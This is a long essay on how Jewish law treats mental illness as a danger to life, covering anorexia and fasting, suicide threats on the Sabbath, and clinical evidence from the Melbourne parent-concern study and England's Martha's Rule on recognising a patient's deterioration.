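Sheilot gives a rough guide to which mental illnesses count as dangerous, since a few rulings about insanity don't settle cases such as a teenager with depression or a soldier with traumatic memories. Psychotic states count by their nature, and any other condition counts if there is even a slight risk that the patient will harm himself or others. Severe mania counts because the exhaustion it causes can be physically dangerous. Anxiety and phobias usually don't count, but a panic attack may become dangerous in a frail patient or one with schizophrenia, so the rabbi must consider the patient's overall condition as well as the attack.

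*Nafshi BiShe'elati* (Rosensweig and Harris, 2025), first published in Hebrew in 2021, is the first systematic treatment. Rosensweig, an Israeli rabbi, and Harris, a Jerusalem psychiatrist, studied together weekly for two years, each teaching the other his subject, and then submitted their rulings to rabbis from across the Orthodox world. The Hebrew edition includes a table that translates the categories of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and the risk factors for each illness into the legal grades.

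For illnesses that don't threaten life, Rosensweig assigns the grade by how far the illness stops a person from functioning. He adds a grade between ordinary illness and danger to life, which the codes reserve for a patient who may lose a limb. Fried and Resnikoff (2023), in *Mental Illness as Mitzta'er*, quote his definitions, and they treat a suicidal depression as a danger to life:

| Grade | Effect of the mental illness | What people may do on the Sabbath |
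|---|---|---|
| Minor discomfort | Hardly affects daily life | Very little |
| Illness without danger | Seriously hampers the main areas of life but doesn't shut them down | Ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work, or do some of it in an unusual way |
| Danger to a limb | Shuts down some or all of the main areas of life for a long time | Break rabbinic prohibitions in the ordinary way |
| Danger to life | Puts the patient at risk of suicide | Break Torah prohibitions |

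Fried and Resnikoff, two American rabbis who call Rosensweig their teacher, doubt the third row. They argue that saving a limb on the Sabbath prevents a permanent loss, whereas a depressed man who can't listen to music on Saturday may be able to resume his life on Sunday. They would limit this grade to patients whom a weekly interruption would set back permanently or delay indefinitely. They also object that a scale based on functioning ignores pain, since a woman who holds down a job may suffer far more during a panic attack than a man in bed with a stomach bug.

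Pain, however, is harder for others to assess, so they consider letting the patient report it, as he reports his need for food on Yom Kippur. They worry that this would be too permissive, and they cite research that people both overstate and understate pain on numerical scales. They suggest combining the patient's report with outward signs such as panic attacks. The patient's word therefore still carries some weight in establishing how much he suffers, which he can feel, but that suffering permits breaches only of rabbinic law.

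Rosensweig warns rabbis against simply looking up answers in the book. He complains that any expert, asked about a disorder, replies that it depends on the specific case. He therefore tells rabbis not to reason directly from one case in the book to another, and to rule only after consulting the person who is asking and, with that person's consent, the clinician. This gives the clinician more to do than under Yannai's rule, where he needed only to say "he must eat". The rabbi has to learn how the illness affects this patient, because no code contains that information.

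A review by Ekstein, in *A Halakhic Guide to Dealing with Mental Illness*, describes the requirement more loosely, as "professional and/or rabbinic consultation". The consultation is meant to settle whether a life is in danger and whether relaxing a religious duty would help the treatment. Ekstein finds many of the book's conclusions obvious, including that saving life overrides other commandments in cases of mental illness too, and values the book for its facts. He cites the Hazon Ish, a twentieth-century authority, who wrote that the principles of the law are usually clear and that most doubts concern their application. On that view, a rabbi who doesn't recognise how dangerous an illness is will get the ruling wrong however well he knows the Talmud.

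Ekstein also credits the book with treating mental illness as illness, where some earlier rabbis and Orthodox therapists had blamed patients for their symptoms. His main reservation is that stories would probably arouse more sympathy than its dry handbook style. The book's acknowledgements thank a psychologist named Meir Eckstein, who is probably the reviewer, so the review may not be independent. In The Jewish Link's *Halacha and Mental Health*, Rosensweig makes a similar point about blame. A man with a high fever who is told to break the Sabbath also learns that people believe him, while a man too depressed to get out of bed may hear only that he can surely manage for 25 hours.

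### Risk that has not yet arrived

Ekstein considers the book most innovative on prevention. If a patient isn't suicidal now but may become so, someone has to decide whether people may break the Sabbath today to prevent that.

The older law partly answers the question. Karo requires only that a doctor say an illness may worsen and become dangerous. Jacob Moelin, a German authority of around 1400, told a man gradually recovering from a loss of reason not to fast on the Ninth of Av, the day of mourning for the Temple. A later commentator extended this ruling to Yom Kippur. Nefesh's *Rosh Hashanah Bi Polar Disorder in Halakha Psychology of the Daf Yomi* applies the principle to bipolar disorder. A patient with mild mania or depression may already count as being in mortal danger, provided people believe that acting now will help prevent the decline.

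That proviso is important because almost any depression might get worse. It is also difficult to apply, since the risk is spread over a long illness but the Sabbath is broken on a single day. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of dying from his illness in the coming year. Spread evenly, this is about 1 in 36,500 on any one day, far below the one in a thousand that people generally consider enough. But if pausing his treatment every Sabbath raised the year's risk by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%, the pauses together would add a one in a thousand chance of death. The rabbi would reach opposite answers depending on whether he considered one Sabbath or all of them. Maimonides' readiness to break a hundred Sabbaths favours considering the whole course of treatment.

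Fried and Resnikoff considered a question from the rabbi of a congregation of more than 400 families. Some of his congregants had panic attacks or harmed themselves, and could sometimes stop an episode by doing something the Sabbath forbids. They told him they occasionally felt they were going to die. Their clinicians saw no immediate danger to life, and the rabbi concluded that the rules for saving life didn't apply.

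Fried and Resnikoff mostly agreed, but they left open the possibility that congregants who harmed themselves were in doubtful danger, because a history of self-harm is one of the best predictors of suicide. They based this on what has happened to other people with the same history, not on the congregants' fear of dying or a doctor's examination. Neither the patient nor the clinician can observe those outcomes during a consultation.

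Their teacher Dov Linzer asked what the statistic meant. Perhaps each episode of self-harm makes a later suicide more likely, or perhaps the underlying distress predicts suicide whether or not the person acts on the urge. In the first case, breaking the Sabbath to stop an episode lowers the danger and can help save a life. In the second, stopping the episode might spare the person pain without making him any safer. Amy Kranzler, a psychologist whom Fried and Resnikoff consulted, supported the first possibility with a leading theory that repeated self-harm gradually wears down a person's natural resistance to it. She presented this as a theory, but a theory may be enough to establish a possible danger to life.

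### A patient with anorexia who insists on fasting

A hypothetical patient, a nineteen-year-old woman, spent part of last year in hospital with anorexia and has since regained the weight. A week before Yom Kippur, she says she feels strong and wants to fast like everyone else in her family. Her psychiatrist says she must eat.

Under Yannai's rule she eats, but she shows no sign of a stupor. She is alert, well informed and perhaps top of her class, and she would pass most tests for the lucid refusal that Berger and Cahan tentatively allow. Yet her illness affects her judgment on exactly the question people are asking her.

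Rabbi Moshe Mordechai Farbstein, a rabbinical judge, writes in *Psychiatry* that any patient, mentally ill or not, may be treated by force when life is at risk. When life is not at risk, people should give weight to a mentally ill patient's wishes as long as they are "healthy wishes" and the refusal isn't part of the illness. He considers a fear that electric shock treatment will harm one's memory healthy, since a person of sound mind might share it.

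Her wish to fast looks healthy by this test because everyone in the synagogue shares it, which is why the day is so dangerous for her. In the National Eating Disorders Association's *Why I WON'T Be Fasting This Yom Kippur*, a former patient recalls that Yom Kippur was her favourite holiday as a teenager, because fasting was normal that day and she could follow her eating disorder without being questioned. The reminder that today is Yom Kippur makes an ordinary patient's request for food more credible, but it gives this patient another reason to refuse food.

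Her insistence on fasting may be a warning sign. Suppose that fasting would cause a dangerous relapse in 10% of patients like her, and that 90% of that group insist on fasting, compared with 60% of the others. Given her insistence, the chance that fasting would endanger her rises from 10% to about 14%. Had she been willing to eat, it would have been under 3%. These figures are invented, but they show how a patient's denial of danger can be evidence of danger, though the codes never treat it that way.

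This also affects how opinions are counted. If her family doctor sees a normal weight and says that she can fast, then under Karo's rule his opinion and hers outweigh the psychiatrist's warning, and she fasts. But she would probably have said the same whatever her condition, so her opinion adds no evidence to the doctor's. If the family leaves it out, the doctors are one against one and she eats. The family could also ask whether the family doctor knows anorexia well enough for his opinion to count. Neither step appears in the codes in this form, but leaving her opinion out follows from Farbstein's reason for disregarding a refusal that the illness produces.

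Those who work with eating disorder patients differ over how broadly to rule out fasting. Tomer Mevorach, a rabbi at Schneider Hospital in Israel, says in an article reported by Israel National News that anorexia patients must eat even late in treatment. He considers malnourished patients plainly in danger. Later the danger is less clear, he says, but fasting can do serious psychological harm, and patients may overestimate their recovery, especially if they eat only because others press them to. In Jewish Journal's *Eating Disorders and the High Holidays*, the clinician Sarah Bateman says that some people can fast and go straight back to their meal plans. She would probably advise against fasting for anyone with a history of anorexia, several signs of past or current restriction, or a feeling of euphoria when eating less.

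Mevorach's rule suits the law better, since eating unnecessarily does far less harm than a relapse. But Bateman's question about euphoria is useful because the patient can answer it truthfully. She may be wrong about whether she can fast safely and still know exactly how going without food makes her feel. Her answer helps the people deciding for her, even though they don't adopt her conclusion.

Mevorach says that eating in small portions on a fast day, as the codes prefer, can have physical and mental consequences and needs serious consideration. Measuring out small amounts of food may be the habit that a patient's treatment for an eating disorder is trying to break. When a woman with depression and an eating disorder, who sometimes fainted during fasts, asked how to make the fast easier, Sheilot's *Fasting in an Unstable Mental State* told her to eat and drink as usual and said she was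 not allowed to be stricter.

She may still feel that she doesn't deserve the exemption. Dovid Goldwasser, a Brooklyn rabbi, told JTA that a heart patient accepts having to eat because he got sick, while someone with an eating disorder may think "I did this to myself". In FEAST's *To Fast or Not to Fast. That is the Question*, a rabbi whose daughter had the illness argues that a patient who fasts against advice when there may be danger has broken Jewish law. That argument appeals to her wish to be observant, which may be stronger than her trust in the psychiatrist. Goldwasser has also adapted a prayer for patients to say before they eat, which begins, according to Jewish Journal, "Since your messengers allowed me to eat on this holy day".

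## Who judges whether a suicide threat is a danger

Fasting can harm a patient with anorexia whatever she decides to do next, but the danger in a suicide threat depends on whether the person acts on it. A rabbi must therefore decide both whether the threat is credible and whether a credible threat permits anyone to break the law. Rulings often don't separate these questions, so a rabbi who says "this is not danger to life" may mean that the person won't attempt suicide, or that the law makes no exception for someone who would.

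Suppose a woman tells her brother on Friday night that she is thinking of killing herself, and he would have to use the telephone to get help. If only the credibility of the threat matters, a small chance that she means it is enough to permit the call, as with any other doubtful danger. If permission also depends on her state of mind, he has to work out whether she is ill, and how ill, before calling.

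### Threats that rabbis doubt

The main rulings on credibility concern abortion. Moshe Sternbuch, a Jerusalem rabbinical judge, considered the case of pregnant unmarried girls who threatened to kill themselves unless they could have an abortion. As Grossman reports, Sternbuch accepted that preventing a mother's suicide can justify an abortion, as any other danger to her life can, if her mental health is shown to be seriously endangered. But he was inclined to dismiss such threats as unserious. He wouldn't automatically accept mental health professionals' assessments either, because he thought they were often speculation. He declined to set a general rule and left each case to a leading rabbi.

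In his responsum about the mother whose fetus had fatal heart defects (7:208), Wosner had a second reason for refusing, besides his doubts about her physician's warning. He thought that permitting the abortion would encourage sinners to be lenient about killing fetuses, which would have troubled him even if her doctor was right.

Sternbuch's principle also applies on the Sabbath. According to Peninei Halakha's *Abortion for a Great Need*, the stricter authorities see the ban on abortion as derived from the ban on murder. If preventing a suicide can justify an abortion, it can certainly justify a telephone call on the Sabbath.

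The strong proof of suicide risk that some rabbis demand before permitting an abortion is not needed on the Sabbath, when a possible danger to life is enough. *The Obligation to Save Life*, an article on Jewish medical law, lists homicide among the three prohibitions that lifesaving never overrides, so a rabbi who places abortion close to homicide has good reason to ask for strong evidence. The earlier formula gave a threshold of about 0.1% for breaking the fast. If a rabbi valued a fetus at a tenth of its mother's life, the same formula would put the threshold for abortion at 1/11, or about 9%. If a psychiatrist's warning then raised the estimated chance of suicide to 2%, the risk would be far too low to permit the abortion but about twenty times what the Sabbath requires. Neither Sternbuch nor Wosner assigns such values, but their caution is reasonable in deciding on an abortion and would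 be reckless in deciding whether to break the Sabbath.

Their distrust of professionals also matters less on the Sabbath. Moses Sofer thought that all doctors were estimating, and a doctor's estimate can still end a fast. So a psychiatrist's warning of suicide may count even if Sternbuch is right that it is often a guess. To dismiss the warning altogether, a rabbi would have to show that psychiatrists know nothing about suicide, not just that they are often wrong.

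The brother also can't follow Sternbuch's recommendation to consult a leading rabbi, because his decision can't wait a few days the way a decision about abortion usually can.

### Threats that rabbis believe and still refuse

David Zvi Hoffmann, a leading German authority of around 1900, ruled on the case of a young man whose father had told him to write at business school on the Sabbath. The son didn't want to, but his mother said she would kill herself if he disobeyed and there was a quarrel at home. Hoffmann answered that a mother's deliberate wish to kill herself to turn her son against the Torah is not the kind of danger to life that sets the Sabbath aside. Otherwise, he wrote, everyone who wanted to lead others into sin would make the same threat. He wouldn't even let the son write with his left hand, which breaks only a rabbinic prohibition. Jewish Vues, retelling the case, gives the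 example of someone using such a threat to make others eat non-kosher food.

Grossman notes that Hoffmann's ruling doesn't depend on doubting the mother, and the arithmetic supports this. Even if only one such threat in fifty were serious, the risk would be 2%, and by the usual treatment of doubt the son should write. But Hoffmann did worry about the credibility of later threats, because he expected people to exaggerate once they learned that threats worked. He therefore weighed future threats as well as this one. The formula leaves out future threats because it considers one case at a time.

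Shlomo Zafrani, a rabbinical judge, ruled similarly about a ruined businessman who told his sister, a senior bank official, that he would kill himself unless she embezzled enough to cover his debts. She believed him and took the money. Zafrani called it theft and said that nobody may sin on behalf of a sinner who threatens suicide.

Yitzchak Zilberstein turned these refusals into a rule. Others may break a prohibition to prevent a suicide only if the person threatening it is a *shoteh*, someone who lacks sound mind. He reasons that a *shoteh* is not in control of what she does, so her threat against herself is like a threat from a stranger who wants to kill her. Making the threat doesn't prove that she is a *shoteh*. One of his grounds for excluding lucid people is that the duty to help applies only to those who cannot help themselves, so nobody has to help someone who can but refuses, even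 if he dies as a result. Zilberstein has applied the rule to abortion and to men who asked a physician for gender-transition surgery and threatened suicide if they were refused.

Taken literally, Zilberstein's rule would forbid the brother to telephone unless his sister was a *shoteh*. None of the cases Grossman describes goes that far, but Zilberstein cites Hoffmann's Sabbath ruling as precedent, so he evidently means the rule to cover the Sabbath.

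### What makes someone a shoteh

The Talmud (Hagigah 3b–4a) identifies a *shoteh* by four signs: he goes out alone at night, sleeps in a cemetery, tears his clothes, and destroys what people give him. Rav Huna required all four, while Rabbi Yohanan thought one was enough. Maimonides treated the signs as examples and defined a *shoteh* as anyone whose mind is constantly confused about some matter, even if he speaks sensibly about everything else. Most authorities follow Rabbi Yohanan and, in practice, Maimonides.

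Rosensweig and Harris conclude that a person's legal status depends on his behaviour, so he can be called a *shoteh* without a diagnosis. They also conclude that there are two kinds of *shoteh*. A complete *shoteh* acts for no evident reason, or for a reason that makes sense to him but plainly conflicts with reality, as in psychosis. A "*shoteh* in one respect" is lucid about everything except one matter. Rosensweig and Harris would use the second label only in clear cases, because most people have oddities. Many authorities also want the behaviour to resemble the Talmud's signs, which harm the person's body, property, mind or dignity and show that he has lost healthy judgment.

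They define the term only to decide who is obliged to keep the commandments. They explicitly exclude marriage, divorce and legal transactions, and they don't offer the definition as a test of whose life others may save.

The label *shoteh* excludes many people who are ill. A man who repeats an action because of obsessive-compulsive disorder is not a *shoteh*, since he knows the repetition is illogical and does it to reduce his anxiety. Moshe Feinstein wouldn't even apply the label to a man who believed he was the Messiah, because the man was acting on a belief, however foolish.

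### People whom the rule leaves out

The Mishnah upholds a divorce document ordered by a man who then immediately kills himself. Yoav Yehoshua Weingarten, who wrote the responsa *Helkat Yoav*, asked why this man isn't a *shoteh*, and answered that some people in great distress come to hate life. He called suicide the greatest folly of all, but held that it doesn't make a person a *shoteh* as long as some purpose can be found in it.

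Combined with Zilberstein's rule, this answer would leave many people with severe depression unprotected. They know where they are and what day it is, and they want to die because they are in pain. Under Weingarten's test the pain is a reason, so they are not *shotim* (the plural of *shoteh*), and under Zilberstein's rule nobody may break the Sabbath for them. A man who wanted to die because he heard voices would be a *shoteh*, so others could break the Sabbath for him, even though both patients may be equally close to death and a hospital might admit both.

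Fried and Resnikoff avoid this result. They reserve *shoteh* for people whose psychosis prevents them from perceiving reality, so they wouldn't apply it to people who injure themselves because of a feeling or mood. They still treat suicidal depression as a danger to life, because they judge whether a person may die separately from whether he has lost his reason.

A defender of Zilberstein could widen the definition instead. Where What When, a Jewish community magazine, explains that suicidal people often believe their death would relieve those around them of a burden, when it would cause them far worse suffering. Rosensweig and Harris describe a complete *shoteh* as someone who acts for a reason that makes sense to him but conflicts with reality, and a person acting on this belief fits that description. They also say that the laws of the *shoteh* apply to a person who goes without food until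 his life is in danger, even if doctors can't tell whether the cause is depression, psychosis or an eating disorder. That is hard to reconcile with Weingarten's answer, which they quote with approval.

Widening the definition would protect more people, but the brother would still have to diagnose his sister, and such a diagnosis can be slow. When Ephraim Zalman Margulies, an authority of around 1800, was asked whether a man with paranoid fears could divorce his wife, he wanted a rabbinical court to examine the man several times on separate days. Repeated examinations are sensible before a divorce, but impossible on a Friday night when someone may not live until morning.

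Zilberstein's own reasoning suggests that the better test is compulsion. He exempts the *shoteh* because she acts under compulsion, and a person can be compelled without being confused. Someone with depression may be able to explain exactly what is happening to her but unable to resist it. She would then also be unable to help herself, so the duty to help her would remain. Sternbuch's wording allows for this, since in the passage that Grossman quotes he calls the woman who threatens suicide "mentally ill" and for that reason compelled, without requiring that she be a *shoteh*. Grossman suggests that Sternbuch may agree with Zilberstein's rule. If so, Sternbuch seems to hold a broader version, in which mental illness is enough.

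Weingarten's ruling doesn't contradict the broader version, because he was deciding whether a man's instruction to write a divorce document was valid. A man can be clear-headed enough to instruct a scribe and still be too ill to keep himself alive.

### Rescuing a person who refuses rescue

Zilberstein's rule also assumes that people need not save someone who has freely chosen to die. Authorities dispute this even for rescues on weekdays. *To Dissuade a Would-Be Suicide*, from the Central Conference of American Rabbis, an organisation of Reform rabbis, contrasts two of them. Joseph Babad, in the nineteenth century, concluded that the command not to "stand idly by" doesn't apply when a person deliberately puts himself in danger. Meir of Rothenburg, in the thirteenth, held that people must save a drowning man even if he shouts at them not to.

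Meir's statement comes from a dispute over a ransom. Two men were held captive, and one of them found enough money to free both. The other refused to pay his share, saying that he had never asked to be freed. Meir made him pay, and compared the case to that of the drowning man.

The CCAR responsum finds better support for Babad in the law of captives. If a man sells himself into slavery, the community must buy him back the first two times, because poverty or some other pressure may have driven him to it. After a third sale, it has no duty to do so. This supports Babad less than it seems to, since the community assumes pressure twice before it infers a free choice. The law also treats repetition as a sign of what the man wants, but in an illness, repetition may show that the illness is getting worse.

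The responsum sides with Meir and requires serious efforts to save the person, although a rescuer need not risk his own life. Orthodox rabbis wouldn't treat a Reform ruling as binding, but Meir is an authority for them too.

Babad's view would not settle the Sabbath question, because he limits the duty to help, while Shmuel proves that the Sabbath may be broken to save a life from the verse about living by the commandments, without mentioning whether the endangered person deserves help. According to dafyomi.co.il's *Do We Desecrate Shabbos for One Who Transgressed?*, the Talmud even has people dig out a burglar on the Sabbath if his tunnel collapses on him, provided that he was no threat to the householder's life. They break the Sabbath to save him even though his own sin put him in danger. The case isn't a precedent for suicide, though, because the burglar wanted to live.

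The law of mourning is more lenient than Zilberstein's rule. The strict law withheld funeral rites from a person who killed himself, but according to the CCAR responsum, later rabbis found ways not to apply it. They said that a person who had been afraid or had changed his mind hadn't committed the crime of suicide. Moses Sofer allowed the family of one person who killed himself to mourn in full, to spare them the stigma. It would be odd to look for every sign of compulsion after a death but presume free choice while the person can still be saved.

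Sheilot states the opposing view most directly, asking what difference it makes whether a person is pursued by bandits "or by himself". In its article on mental disorders, Sheilot says that depression usually leaves a person's general sanity intact and ranks it among the leading risk factors for suicide, so by that account someone can be sane, ill and in danger. Feinstein and the Mizrachi brothers counted insanity as dangerous because it can lead to suicide. They don't decide between the two views, since the people they discussed had lost their reason and would also qualify under Zilberstein's rule.

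The view that a danger from oneself is like any other danger fits the rest of the law better. The only difficult case for this view is Hoffmann's mother, who was trying to get something.

### A threat used as leverage

The patient who asks for food on Yom Kippur reports what he feels, and people believe him because nobody else can feel it. Hoffmann's mother reported what she intended to do if her son disobeyed her, so she stood to gain if he believed her. A woman who tells her brother that she can't go on is much closer to the patient, because she is describing her own heart's bitterness and has asked nothing of him, except perhaps to listen.

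Whether the forbidden act would treat the danger, or only satisfy a demand, separates most of the cases:

| Person | Forbidden act | How it would reduce the danger | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of a student | Her son writes in class | Only by giving in to her | Hoffmann forbids it |
| Ruined businessman | His sister embezzles money | By paying the debts behind his despair | Zafrani forbids it |
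| Pregnant girl | Abortion | By ending the pregnancy behind her despair | Sternbuch permits it if the danger is established; Zilberstein only if she is a *shoteh* |
| Daughter in hospital | Her parents talk to her by telephone | By calming her during an attack | Sheilot permits it if necessary |

The businessman is the hardest to classify, because he was making a demand and may also have been desperate. Making a demand doesn't mean that a person is safe. His sister could have refused him the money and called for help, so she was wrong to think that she had to choose between stealing and letting him die.

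Hoffmann's student could have done the same. Hoffmann ruled only on the writing, and his reasoning doesn't justify ignoring the mother. He feared that people would use threats to make others sin. A mother who wants her son to write in class gains nothing if he telephones for a doctor instead, so doing so wouldn't encourage further threats. Read this way, Hoffmann's ruling is compatible with breaking the Sabbath to protect her, and the family doesn't have to decide whether she meant the threat.

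Zilberstein's rule is too broad because it treats suicide threats used as leverage the same as those made in distress. His best argument for the rule is that, without it, people could suspend any law by threatening suicide. That argument has no force when the person has made no demand, and little when others would act on the Sabbath only to keep her alive.

### The hospital telephone

A parent asked the rabbis at Sheilot about a seventeen-year-old daughter who had been in hospital for a month with suicidal tendencies and a history of self-injury. In difficult weeks she needed conversation and encouragement to keep her from injuring herself, and the staff often had no time to provide them. The parent asked whether the daughter could call on Sabbaths and festivals, and whether the parents could carry a phone. In *Phone Calls on Shabbat*, the rabbi permits them to speak with her if the calls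 are necessary to prevent self-harm and they can't be at her side.

He doesn't ask whether she is a *shoteh* or require a psychiatrist to confirm the danger, but he also doesn't explain who decides that a call is necessary. The parents can't tell from a ringing phone how bad the attack is, so they have to answer to find out. In practice the daughter judges the danger when she decides to call. Her parents would be wise to tell her before the Sabbath that they will always answer, because she may not call when she most needs to if she fears she is making them sin. The answer doesn't deal separately with carrying the phone, though permission to take urgent calls is of little use if the phone is in another room.

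### Repeated self-injury

The danger is harder to judge when someone injures herself repeatedly without saying that she wants to die. Fried and Resnikoff left open whether the congregants who did this were in doubtful danger, and none of the experts they consulted thought that such a person needs to go into hospital immediately. They therefore tell the rabbi to speak with the person's clinician, who may know how much danger she is in at a particular time.

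Authorities disagree about how likely a future danger must be to justify breaking the Sabbath. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Conduct on Weekdays as a Standard for Pikuach Nefesh*, Eliezer Waldenberg allowed it for even a remote chance of present danger, but for a future danger only if it was likely. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach disputed this. On Waldenberg's view, a person's history of self-injury might not be enough by itself, since a suicide may be years away or never happen. If the same person says tonight that she is thinking of killing herself, the danger is present, so a remote chance is enough.

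For most episodes, Fried and Resnikoff look for a soothing activity that avoids a full breach of the Sabbath. Someone who sews to hold off the urge could put stitches in an old rag she will throw away, and someone who runs could run in Sabbath clothes. If no altered version works, they permit breaches of rabbinic law because of her suffering.

Resnikoff and Fried also consider whether extreme suffering could permit a breach of Torah law, since some authorities regard endless torture as equal to death. They leave that judgment to the sufferer. The rabbi has to explain the standard to her beforehand, because he can't question her at the height of her distress. Resnikoff and Fried disagree about the standard. Resnikoff's is whether the pain is unbearable, and Fried's is whether she would rather be dead than go on suffering it.

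They don't discuss the possibility that a person who answers yes to Fried's question is disclosing a wish to die. If she is, then by their own ruling on suicidal depression she may be in real danger, not just in pain that resembles a danger to life. She needs people to get help for her, as well as permission to write or sew. Resnikoff's question is safer as a rule about pain, because a person can answer yes without the rabbi missing something worse.

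### Calling at once

The brother on Friday night doesn't need to resolve any of this. *The obligation to desecrating Shabbos in order to help save someone's life*, a guide based on Shneur Zalman's code, says that a person who stops to ask permission sheds blood, and that the rabbi he asks should be ashamed because he ought to have taught the rule in public. All Daf's *Saving a Life on Shabbat* instead quotes the Jerusalem Talmud as saying that the rabbi sheds blood and the questioner is merely at fault. According to both, rabbis should announce in advance that saving life comes first.

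For suicide, that announcement would have to say specifically that people can call an emergency number or a crisis line for someone who says she wants to die. People already know that they may call an ambulance for a heart attack, but they may not know that they can call in this case, and someone who has heard only of Hoffmann's ruling might think it is forbidden. Schachter's pandemic ruling about the telephone is the right model because it requires no diagnosis.

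The sister may take back her threat while her brother is calling for help. Under the Jerusalem Talmud's rule for Yom Kippur, a patient who says he can manage the fast still eats if the doctor doesn't know whether he can. The sister's assurance deserves no more weight than the patient's, and her brother knows less than a doctor would, so he should finish the call and stay with her until help arrives.

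## How accurately patients, clinicians and machines recognise danger

The brother who finishes the call treats his sister's assurance as weak evidence. The earlier calculation about the father used the same reasoning, but with invented figures. Researchers have measured similar figures for worried parents, suicide-prediction software and chatbots, although none of them studied a fast and most counted serious illness rather than danger to life.

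Their results need two terms. The *sensitivity* of a warning is the share of people in danger for whom it sounds, and its *specificity* is the share of safe people for whom it stays silent. A smoke alarm that goes off for every fire and every slice of toast has perfect sensitivity and poor specificity. Together the two figures show how far a warning, or its absence, should change the odds of danger:

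- A warning multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity).
- The absence of a warning multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

If a sign appears in 80% of patients who are in danger and 20% of those who aren't, seeing it multiplies the odds of danger by four, and not seeing it divides them by four.

### Parents who say a child is getting worse

In 2020 a Melbourne health service told staff in its emergency department and children's wards to ask the adult with each child, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before every check of the child's vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers 26 months and more than 24,000 children. Of the children whose carers voiced concern at some point, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the rest, and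 1.1% went on a ventilator, compared with 0.2%.

A parent's concern was more strongly linked with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was, even after adjustment for other differences between the children. In about 19% of cases, the concern came before any vital sign was abnormal, by a median of more than seven hours.

The study probably overstates how accurately parents recognise danger. According to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025), 73,845 children were eligible, but staff recorded an answer for only a third of them, and they may have asked more reliably when a child looked ill. Staff also acted on what parents told them. If a mother's worry brought a senior doctor who then moved her child to intensive care, her worry helped to cause the outcome it seemed to predict. The link between parents' concern and death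 disappeared after adjustment, but too few children died for this to mean much.

None of this easily explains the seven hours. A parent who worries while the monitor still shows normal readings isn't just reacting to the monitor. She may have noticed something that no instrument on the ward records, such as her son not complaining about the needle when he usually would.

The finding applies more to the daughter's situation than to her father's, because these parents were judging somebody else's condition. Under Shneur Zalman's rules, a layman's warning no longer counts once an expert disagrees. The Melbourne figures are a reason to give a close relative's warning more weight than that, at least when she is reporting a change the doctor had no chance to see. But they don't justify preferring her judgment to the doctor's in general, since 93% of the children whose carers were worried never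 needed intensive care.

*Caregiver alignment with triage acuity levels* compared parents' judgments with nurses' rather than with outcomes. It covered 2,126 children in two Swiss emergency departments, and parents and triage nurses agreed about urgency in 89% of cases. Parents rated the child's condition as more urgent in 7% and less urgent in 4%. Such high agreement suggests that parents aren't generally hysterical, but it can't show whether they know anything the nurses don't, because a parent who correctly spotted something the nurse missed would count as wrong. Parents were more likely to rate the illness as less urgent than the nurse did when the main complaint was fever, and Maimonides and Karo both list a high enough fever among the dangers.

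### Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule gives patients and relatives in England a formal way to challenge the staff's judgment. It is named after Martha Mills, who was thirteen when she fell off her bicycle and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital and died in 2021. Staff hadn't responded to her family's concerns, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier (NHS England, *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*, 2026). Under the rule, staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also call for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

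NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the results of the first 19 months, sorted by who made the call:

| Caller | Calls | Calls that concerned acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Staff were right about deterioration most often, but families identified more than twice as many cases because they made many more calls. More than a third of the other calls still concerned clinical problems, such as a delayed test or a missing drug.

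Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for instance to intensive care, and 1,930 led to some other change in treatment. In the remaining 42%, the reviewers gave advice but did not change treatment. NHS England reasonably describes such transfers as potentially life-saving, but these figures don't show how many of the patients would have been moved a few hours later anyway.

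Nurses calculate an early warning score from measurements such as pulse and temperature. From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the patient's last score before the call would have prompted a review on its own. In 1,816 of 2,255 cases (81%), it would not have, yet 254 of those patients then needed a transfer and 994 needed other treatment.

The figures support the conclusion that, more than a thousand times in ten months, someone knew about a deterioration that the measurements didn't show. Some of those callers were staff, and the published figures don't separate them. The figures don't establish that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients, because Martha's Rule calls mostly come from cases in which the ordinary system has already failed. When a score is high enough, staff usually respond, so the family has no reason to call. NHS England warns against using the data to compare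 the two methods.

Patients' own calls were the least accurate, though the principle that the heart knows its own bitterness might suggest they would be the most accurate. One explanation is that patients who are getting dangerously ill become too weak or confused to phone, so their relatives call instead. The rabbis expected something similar when they attributed a sick man's denial to stupor. Patients may also call about problems they know best but that aren't signs of deterioration, such as pain or a drug that hasn't arrived.

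The results of the daily question are more favourable to patients' judgment. The question prompted 448 of the calls about deterioration, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment, compared with 71% of calls with another cause. The difference is modest, and staff may have asked a relative in some cases, but the result suggests that asking sick people how they feel brings out useful information they might not have volunteered.

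Good evidence supports a weaker version of the Talmud's self-knowledge argument. Doctors and instruments can miss important information that somebody at the bedside has, so even Mar bar Rav Ashi's hundred doctors could miss something that the patient's wife can see. But much of the evidence comes from relatives, and none of it shows that a patient's private sensations are the best source.

Data from Martha's Rule can't show how many dangers patients and families miss, because they cover only the people who call. An interim evaluation at three hospitals found obstacles for people who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment or face language difficulties, and for young people without a guardian. Only 32% of the public had heard of the rule in September 2025, so a patient who hasn't called may be well or may not know that she can. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es*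 (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by July 2026, and emergency departments are due to adopt the rule by March 2028. A pilot in seven hospital trusts produced only 69 calls in about half a year, but some ended in urgent surgery or intensive care.

### When a parent is not worried

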